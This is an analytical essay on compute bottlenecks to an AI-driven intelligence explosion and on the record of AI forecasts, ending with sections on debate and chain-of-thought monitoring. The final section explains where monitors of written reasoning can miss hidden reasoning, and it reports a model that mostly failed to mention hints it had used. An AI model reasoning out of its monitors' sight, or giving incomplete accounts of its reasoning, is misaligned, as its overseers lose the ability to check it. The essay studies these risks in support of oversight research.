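The clearest model of this problem comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They write the speed at which methods improve as

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ,

where A is the quality of the methods, K the compute available for research, and L the labour of people and AI systems. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. θ is a constant. F combines the two inputs:

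F(K, L) = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ sets how much compute matters compared with labour, and the elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is exactly 1, F becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows F for equal weights as labour grows and compute stays at 1.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
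| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

Economists call labour and compute complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. With σ below 1, even a million times as much labour cannot make up for the missing compute. This definition of "complements" is stricter than the inequality for methods and chips, which all three columns satisfy.

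Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. Better methods let the same chips run more copies of it, so L grows with A. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on σ. The last column shows how the growth rate of A eventually changes with each doubling of A, for the made-up values φ = 0.3, λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5.

| Elasticity | Condition for runaway progress | Example |
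| --- | --- | --- |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | falls by 38% |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | falls by 16% |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | rises by 15% |

In the first case, F reaches a ceiling, so the extra labour soon stops helping. Runaway progress would then require φ above 1, in which case a human staff of constant size would have been enough to produce it. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

The ceiling on the speed of progress can still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case where compute and labour are mild complements, with ρ = −0.2, or an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then speed up progress about 30 times. An elasticity below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but a laboratory might still make what would be decades of progress at today's pace in a year or two.

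Forethought points out that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If methods that are twice as good allow twice as many experiments and twice as much AI labour, F doubles whatever σ is, and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 in all three cases. This holds only if experiments can stay the same size. If an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the biggest training run, better methods improve the experiment and the training run equally, and the laboratory can run no more experiments than before.

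### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way laboratories spent their money between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory buys more of it per employee, and σ is the strength of that response:

ln(compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute).

They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. (The years they list for the four companies add up to only 25.) They estimated σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. At that value, if the price of compute halved, a laboratory would use six times as much of it per employee.

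They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, which they measured as research compute divided by training compute. This gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour does not help without more experiments.

The same accounts can give both answers. Suppose a laboratory's staff and wages stay the same while the price of compute falls to a tenth and its spending on research compute rises tenfold. It then has 100 times as much compute per employee after a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ = 2. If its largest training run has also become 100 times as big, each near-frontier experiment needs 100 times as much compute and costs ten times as much, so the laboratory can afford only as many as before. The number of experiments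 per employee has not changed despite the tenfold change in price, so by this measure σ = 0.

Compute became much cheaper per FLOP, but training runs grew so fast that near-frontier experiments became more expensive for AI labs. Meanwhile, the labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If the relevant price is per FLOP, the growing share means the labs were substituting compute for other inputs, but if it is per experiment, they probably could not do without compute.

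The second estimate rests on very weak data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on OpenAI's compute in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, with experiments taking 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had been constant, but there is no public evidence that it was.

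The first estimate is less certain than its standard error suggests. Whitfill and Wu write that all their checks gave similar results, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing 1. Data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Neither 0.89 nor 1.49 is clearly different from 1.

### How much compute past inventions needed

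Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. All 36 were used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the models they were based on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

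| Innovation | Purpose | Experiments, FLOPs | Chips, teraflops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte-pair encoding | cuts text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | processes all positions at once | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | rescales numbers inside the network | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | reduces memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | splits the weights, and the numbers used to update them, over many GPUs | negligible | 50,000 |

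A single Rubin GPU at its 16-bit peak could repeat all the published Transformer experiments in less than three hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation because they produce the same results more efficiently, so a short test is enough. Some of these tests, like ZeRO's, still needed many GPUs.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a legal limit on compute. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have blocked about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to do so in rival countries.

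The catalogue does not fully support this conclusion. Published papers leave out most failed attempts, and often the later, larger runs that showed which ideas still worked at scale. The count also treats all 36 innovations as equally important. The Transformer would have fit within both limits, but its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so researchers working within them would have gained much less from it. But they would also have used their compute more carefully, and might have found methods that work well with little of it.

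The trend in the catalogue helps to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two definitions. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the compute behind an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute for training leading models grew four- to fivefold. So when training runs grew tenfold, experiments grew roughly fourfold. They should have grown tenfold if they had to keep pace with the largest models, and need not have grown at all if their size did not matter. The growth that experiments needed may lie between these two, although researchers may also have used more compute because they had it.

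The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that research on methods depends only on compute for experiments. Halving the growth of compute therefore also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If the model includes human researchers as a second input, growth in task length still falls by about 45 per cent.

### The September 2026 calibration

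Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the feedback loop without first estimating σ. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up without more people or chips, is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the percentage improvement in methods from 1 per cent more research
- the proportional gain in research from one more point of AI capability
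- the points of capability gained from a given proportional improvement in methods.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Research inputs and the efficiency of methods have both roughly tripled each year, so the first number is about 1. The third is about 6.5, based on how the index rises with training compute, so a 1 per cent improvement in methods adds about 0.065 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 if an extra point makes research more than about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5) more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

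Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent for each point on the index. In an April 2026 report, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and 16 gains of 9 per cent multiply to about 4. At 9 per cent per point, a 1 per cent improvement in methods leads to a further improvement of only about 0.6 per cent, so progress would slow without more people or chips. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, Anthropic's staff would have had to become about ten times as productive.

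Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It is also for Claude Mythos Preview, not the model that was 16 points ahead. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and they expect each new point to be worth more than the last, so the gain from the newest models may be closer to 15 per cent.

Some kinds of improvement will also run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed gained, and the returns on spending on them diminished much more slowly. Kernels are also limited by the chip's peak speed. FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71 per cent of the B200's peak, so no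 rewriting can make it more than about 1.4 times as fast on that chip. AI systems that are best at such work could cause a burst of progress that soon ends.

### What faster staff are worth

Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. The disagreement is again about how much labour can do with limited compute. If σ is 1, Anthropic's figure implies that ten times as much labour makes progress 1.5 times as fast, while Redwood's implies 2.7 times as fast.

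In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported new evidence on whether methods can advance without more hardware, after its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

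On those figures, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. A fourfold gain in productivity should have sped it up by a factor of 1.3 by Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 by Redwood's. METR's result therefore fits Redwood's guess better, unless productivity had risen about 18-fold by October. The comparison is rough, because METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

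Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But no one has observed a leading laboratory whose supply of chips has stopped growing. Laboratories have also been giving a larger share of their chips to AI models that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

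### Why two autumn papers find an explosion possible

Chan and colleagues accept that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They focus more on what would happen once AI systems did all the research. In their calculation, progress accelerates when the ratio r = λ ÷ (1 − φ) is above 1. This is the same as φ + λ > 1, which is Whitfill and Wu's condition for substitutes.

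Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, had estimated r from the history of three fields of AI research. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three fields the likely range included values below 1. Chan and colleagues average the underlying numbers to get λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01. With those values, each doubling in the efficiency of methods would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

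A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the speed of discovery. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1. With λ = 1 and the same ratio r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The larger problem is that laboratories were rapidly adding compute during the years the estimates come from. Chips may have produced some of the progress attributed to researchers, in which case r is too high.

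Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models an intelligence explosion without assuming full automation. The explosion requires fast enough improvement in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets from each chip on those tasks. If only the share improves, laboratories spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks. If only efficiency improves, research is held up by the tasks that still need people. For each, Tadepalli calculates a return that must exceed 1, and gets 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

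Tadepalli's model uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, a value that makes an explosion practically impossible in Whitfill and Wu's model. The results differ because the scarce input in Tadepalli's model is human work, which AI can gradually take over, while in Whitfill and Wu's it is compute for experiments, which AI labour cannot replace. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments and counts only the chips that run AI researchers.

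The disagreement therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if they do, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is not possible. They consider the question unresolved and ask for more data. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and might learn to do it better. The work on 4-bit training suggests that small runs can be insufficient, since the ranking of recipes there did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

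### The measurement that would decide it

For each method it tested at several sizes, a laboratory could search its records for the smallest run that correctly predicted whether the method would help its largest model. If that size has stayed about the same while the largest models grew a hundredfold, a fixed stock of chips can support much more progress. If it has also grown a hundredfold, researchers would soon run short of useful experiments once the laboratory stopped adding chips. Whitfill and Wu's formula includes a number for how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs, but they treat it as constant. Tadepalli would rather measure how quickly AI is becoming more efficient. This measurement would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty in that model, but it would not show whether experiments are the bottleneck.

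Laboratories could also measure σ directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Because this is expensive, they also propose asking managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably not settle much. In the earlier table, doubling labour raises output to 1.33 when σ is 0.5 and to 1.46 when σ is 2, and few managers could judge so small a difference. Ten times the labour raises output to 1.82 and 4.33 respectively, a difference that an experiment could detect. Laboratories can't hire ten times as many researchers for a trial, but they can run ten times as many AI agents on one team's projects while keeping that team's compute for experiments fixed.

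## What could be foreseen, and what that means for planning safety research

A laboratory could give one team ten times as many AI agents but no extra chips and measure how much faster its research goes, but it still couldn't predict which methods the agents would find. Rosenberg argued that people judge inventions badly while the technologies they depend on are missing. If he is right, planning around future methods is close to hopeless. We can test his claim against dated predictions if we score separately whether people foresaw that a capability would arrive, when it would arrive, and which method would provide it.

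The New York World's Fair exhibited a videophone in 1964. Gwern recalls in *Timing Technology* that people long cited it as a device nobody wanted, until video calls became ordinary on smartphones. Anyone who forecast the videophone in 1964 was right about the capability, but decades too early and wrong to expect a special telephone.

### Moravec's forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, spent 30 years using the speed of computers to forecast human-level machines. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that human vision performs 10 billion simple operations on pixels every second. His laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, could perform about 6,000, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He thought engineers could close a gap of that size within a decade by linking many processors.

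Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, lists how his estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain changed. The last row of the table comes from Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which bases its estimate on the retina. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ instructions a second in all. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

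| Date of estimate | Operations per second | Machine and expected date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 10¹² | a million linked chips, in ten years with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | a supercomputer, in about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | a $10,000 computer, by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | a $1,000 computer, in the 2020s |

The hardware forecasts in the last two rows were good. By around 2020, a gaming card for under $1,000 could do about 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Even people who followed Moravec's numbers underestimated graphics chips. A forecaster writing in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* (2009) had expected a $1,000 machine of the required speed around 2020, but found two years later that GPUs had already put one within a hobbyist's reach.

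Predicted dates for intelligence itself were less accurate. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec expected in his 1988 book that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010, and that strong AI would arrive with them. Yudkowsky puts the hardware milestone in 2008, but Moravec mentions in his own notes a university cluster that passed it in 2004. Either way, the hardware arrived on time, but strong AI had not arrived by 2010. In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec moved the start of real competition with human intelligence to 2050.

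Much of the error came from counting the computation needed to run a mind but not to train one. At 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, training the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 would take 2,000 years. But in 1998 Moravec also predicted that supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would learn from large training sets and that companies would copy the results into many cheaper machines. Companies produced language models this way about 20 years later. A computer 1,000 times as powerful would finish the Llama 3 training run in two years.

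### Whether speed was the only thing missing

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought AI needed new theories more than faster computers. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a memo filed under McCarthy's initials, expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. It also proposes a way to test whether only speed was missing. If so, somebody could already demonstrate human-level vision in slow motion, since by Moravec's own figures a newer computer could process one picture completely in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

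The test works for a program that somebody has already written, but fails for one that has to learn. Training AlexNet at a million operations a second would have taken thousands of years, so nobody could have done it in 1976, even slowly. McCarthy was right that the ideas of 1976 were not enough, since backpropagation and attention came into use later. His other claim, that existing computers could reach human level if programmed well enough, has no support so far. Moravec expected bigger computers to help researchers find better algorithms, and the variations that the Transformer's designers tested are an example.

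Most AI researchers agreed with McCarthy about hardware. Gwern quotes Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, who reported in 1970 that colleagues mostly expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years and largely agreed that hardware was not the chief obstacle. Gwern estimates that they had too little computing power by a factor of a million or more. Their range of dates was wide enough that it may well prove right, but they were wrong about which complement was missing.

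Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has the best record on dates. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reports that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval from 2018 to 2036. His forecast has hardly changed since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his current target as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, which may be easier than what he had in mind in 2009. One of his inputs was too optimistic. He expected computers doing 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second to be commonplace by 2020, but in 2026 that speed still takes 250 Rubin GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic. Other errors can cancel out a wrong input, so one good date is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

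### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote the most detailed forecast of this kind. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defines transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her report compared the compute that developers could afford with several guesses at what such a system would need. One guess started from the human brain, and the largest from all the computation in every animal brain during evolution. If growth is constant, the waiting time is

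years = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth).

Ajeya Cotra's forecast assumed that compute would grow and methods would improve, both at rates that slowed over time. It gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

Six years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's inputs with measurements from 2020 to 2025. She came close on spending and on the price of computing. She expected the efficiency of methods to grow about 30 per cent a year, but it tripled each year. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years that compounds to an error of about 230-fold, of which methods alone account for a factor of 65. If the gap in 2020 was a factor of 10¹², the formula gives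 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the measured one.

Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because a transformative system would be a harder target than a benchmark. But AlexNet was a small network by 2020 standards. If the most important methods help more at larger scales, as the LSTM experiments suggest, a study of the compute needed to match AlexNet will miss most of their benefit.

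By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. A later recalculation, using measured growth rates in an updated version of her model, gave a date of 2030. This reflects well on the model's structure, although nobody can check the date yet. Her 2020 estimate gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. One critic, Marius Hobbhahn, blamed this overconfidence partly on her use of single values for uncertain growth rates.

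### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that no such calculation could work. In his view, the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be charted reliably. He compared Cotra's approach to noting that a brain uses 20 watts and concluding that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that researchers look for methods that need less computation, so by 2040 they would be using one that nobody in 2020 could describe, and it would use computation differently.

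Cotra's report had partly anticipated this objection. She argued that by the time developers can afford the expensive route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. Her defenders therefore read the result as a soft upper limit on the date. Yudkowsky replied that the expensive route might not work. He suspected that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, however much compute it got. He also didn't expect much from mixture-of-experts networks, though he mentioned them mainly as an example of a possible cheaper route.

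Later models have counted against both of those guesses, and the upper limit has held up well. Yudkowsky's objection to the assumption of steady progress was more convincing. He pointed out that if methods halved the compute needed every two or three years, someone using only techniques from before the Transformer should be able to match GPT-2 (2019) with about twice its compute. The extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues suggests a factor closer to 77. A forecaster in 2016 who projected a smooth trend would have missed that jump. Yudkowsky also expected AI well before 2050, whether or not it came from deep learning, and Astral Codex Ten credits him with getting this right.

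### Forecasts less than a year ahead

Short forecasts avoid most of this trouble because the method has less time to change. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by December the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that a model reached about 12 hours in February, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She then raised her forecast to over 100 hours. In November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put public models at up to 27 hours. METR used new and harder tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Cotra's first forecast may have been better than her revised one.

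In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra also scored ten of her forecasts about specific tasks. She had given AI systems an 80 per cent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20 per cent chance for each of the other five. By August, they had clearly managed two of the first group, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the mathematical olympiad, and probably a third. They had arguably managed one of the second group, producing mathematics good enough for a leading journal. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. But with four and a half months left, well-chosen probabilities would also have produced about these counts.

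Forecasts that look even slightly further ahead are less stable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster's median date for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Like Cotra's ten predictions, this milestone describes what AI will do but not how it will work.

### People who named the method

A few people named a method before the hardware and tools it needed existed. In the 1980s, supporters of neural networks relied on what Yudkowsky calls the "100-step rule". Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can fit only about 100 steps into the time it takes to recognise something, and must do a great deal in parallel. Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, added that nearly all the transistors in an ordinary computer were in its memory, where they sat idle. They were right about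 where computing was going, but they were too early, and Hillis's company failed.

Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same rule. Chips do consecutive steps far faster than neurons, and a fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one, but a parallel machine can't imitate a fast serial one. Someone who understood intelligence might therefore be able to design a system that runs its operations in long chains and needs fewer of them than the brain does. Nobody has built such a system, so it is too early to judge whether he is right.

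In 2007 Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun argued for deep networks in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, when support vector machines were more popular. They compared how large each method has to be to represent certain functions. To tell whether 20 binary digits contain an odd number of ones, a common type of support vector machine needs on the order of 2²⁰ examples, or about a million. A network with several layers can do it with a few dozen units, because each layer combines results from the one before. Bengio and LeCun could work this out without a fast chip or a large dataset. NVIDIA introduced CUDA in the same year, and ImageNet appeared two years later. They also had high hopes for training layers one at a time on unlabelled data, a method AlexNet did not use.

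Other experts made predictions about methods that did not work out.

| Prediction | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel machines for brain-like networks | 1980s | right, about 25 years early |
| Parallel machines for logical inference (the Fifth Generation project) | 1982 | wrong |
| Central training, with copies on cheap machines | 1998 | right |
| Deep networks will overtake support vector machines | 2007 | right within about five years |
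| Capsule networks will replace convolutional ones | 2017 | wrong so far |
| Flexible chips will overtake GPUs | 2020 | wrong so far |
| The GPT design will level off soon after GPT-3 | 2021 | wrong |
| A chip that runs only Transformers will pay off | 2024 | its maker changed the plan |

Three of the eight predictions were right. That share isn't a reliable success rate, because it covers only predictions that people still remember, and forgotten failures would lower it. Some of the predictions were also more tentative than others. Three correct predictions are still enough to reject the claim that nobody can tell in advance, but someone reading all eight when they appeared would probably have had trouble picking out the three. The best clue may be whether the argument depended on the missing hardware or tools. Bengio and LeCun's argument did not, whereas a speed test on the machines of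 2007 would have.

### Small bets and second attempts

Gwern reaches a similar conclusion from consumer technology. In 1988 a book about the MIT Media Lab described much of what people later did with broadband and smartphones, yet few people in the book got rich from those ideas. Being right about the idea didn't help someone who started a company five years too soon. Virtual reality, for example, had to wait until small screens and sensors became cheap, which happened only because manufacturers made billions of smartphones. Researchers are poor guides to timing, because few will announce that their own field should stop for 20 years.

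Gwern suggests spreading small bets across ideas and retrying those that failed. This approach follows Thompson sampling, a rule for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, in which the probability of picking an option equals the current estimate of the chance that it is best. An idea with a 5 per cent chance of being best gets about 5 per cent of the attempts. Repeated failure reduces its share, but never to zero. An investor might retry a good idea after 2.5 years, then after another 5, 10 and 20, or each time computing becomes ten times cheaper.

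Starting from 1986, when backpropagation became widely known, the calendar schedule would have prompted new trials around 1988, 1993, 2003 and 2023, the last of them more than a decade after the success of 2012. A schedule tied to the price of computing would have prompted a new trial when GPUs became easy to program. It would also have helped with virtual reality. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says that somebody could have built his headset for about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention.

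If a method's advantage grows with scale, a small trial may show little or none of it, a weakness of small bets that Gwern's examples do not show. Funding an idea until it matures is also expensive. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that going from a research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration usually takes ten to twenty years, and he counts about sixty for neural networks.

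### When to start safety research

AI safety researchers have the same problem, since they may have to study systems that do not exist yet. In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called this nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the less clearly we can see its form. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of one kind of AI may find that developers built another kind, or that later tools make the same work easy. Ord thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

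Ord gave several reasons to start some work early. Early work can show that a field is heading in the wrong direction, and correcting it is more useful the sooner it happens. People who train early can use their training for longer. An hour spent persuading others to join might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in order, the same kind of dependence that leaves a GPU idle. If a project needs three consecutive stages of two years each and a new kind of AI can be foreseen only four years ahead, hiring more people at that point will not finish the project in time. Ord was least sure of this reason because he did not know how many years ahead such projects need to start.

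Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, pointed out a further reason, which Ord added to his essay. If AI arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on its safety by then, so each extra hour of early work counts for more. This reason looks stronger now than it did in 2014, when Ord used an expert survey with a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord has since argued that the evidence cannot settle the date and that people should plan a portfolio of work to fit that uncertainty.

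### Debate, a safety method that had to wait

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems defend different answers, each attacks the other's claims, and a human judge picks a winner. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. Debate can also reduce how much the judge has to check. If a game offers 30 moves at each of ten turns, checking every possibility means reading 30¹⁰, or about 600 trillion, lines of play. In a debate, each side names its best reply and the judge reads one line of ten moves.

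No AI system of 2018 could argue well in ordinary language, so "AI Safety via Debate" tested a toy version of debate using images. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program, which saw only six pixels in total. The judge identified the digit correctly 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when the pixels were chosen at random. The next year, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested using people as debaters until language models improved. In 2022, researchers in New York found that short written debates between people did not help judges answer difficult questions about a text.

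Better debaters arrived with the large language models of 2023. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue about stories that the judges could not read in full. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without debate. In a Google DeepMind study the same year, debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information.

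The debate proposal came six years before the capable models it needed. It did not go out of date because it assumes only that AI systems can argue, whatever network they run on. This limited the problem Ord calls nearsightedness, that work done far in advance is harder to aim well. Writing a few papers also took few resources. After the failed trials of 2022, it made more sense to try again with stronger debaters, as Gwern would recommend, than to give up.

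### Readable reasoning

Another safety method depends on the design of today's networks. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or a second model can check the text for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, argues that this check is possible partly because of how Transformers work.

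A Transformer can train on all positions at once because each layer uses results only from the layers below it. For the same reason, a result from the top layer cannot return to the bottom layer unless the model writes it down as a token. If each of 80 layers does one step, the model can do at most 80 steps in a row before it has to write something. A problem that takes 8,000 consecutive steps would need about 100 tokens along the way. For long enough problems, the model therefore has to use text that outsiders can read as its working memory.

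The argument does not cover reasoning that a model can complete between writing one token and the next. In 2025 Anthropic gave its models hints to the answers to test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using them only about a quarter of the time. Using a hint takes few steps, so the model could do it without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues also warn that further training could make the written reasoning less readable, and that a different network could remove the need for it.

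In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a language model that fed its last internal vector back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. These vectors had to be computed one after another during training, as in an LSTM. That slows training, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep reasoning in text. The reason is weaker in reinforcement learning, where models already spend most of their time generating one token at a time.

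Apple's method for training recurrent networks in parallel could weaken it further, though perhaps not by much. The method was fast because those networks were not really doing thousands of steps that depended on one another. It would probably lose much of that speed on a network with a long chain of reasoning hidden in its internal state. Nobody has tested this on a large model trained to reason.

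Korbak and colleagues advise developers to consider whether a model's reasoning will be readable when they choose a new architecture. Safety researchers could also prepare now for reasoning that isn't readable, by building small models that reason in vectors and testing whether any monitor can follow them. By Ord's standards this early work is risky, since developers may never adopt such a design. But the experiments would be cheap, and researchers might have little time to begin them if chips or training methods made hidden reasoning profitable.
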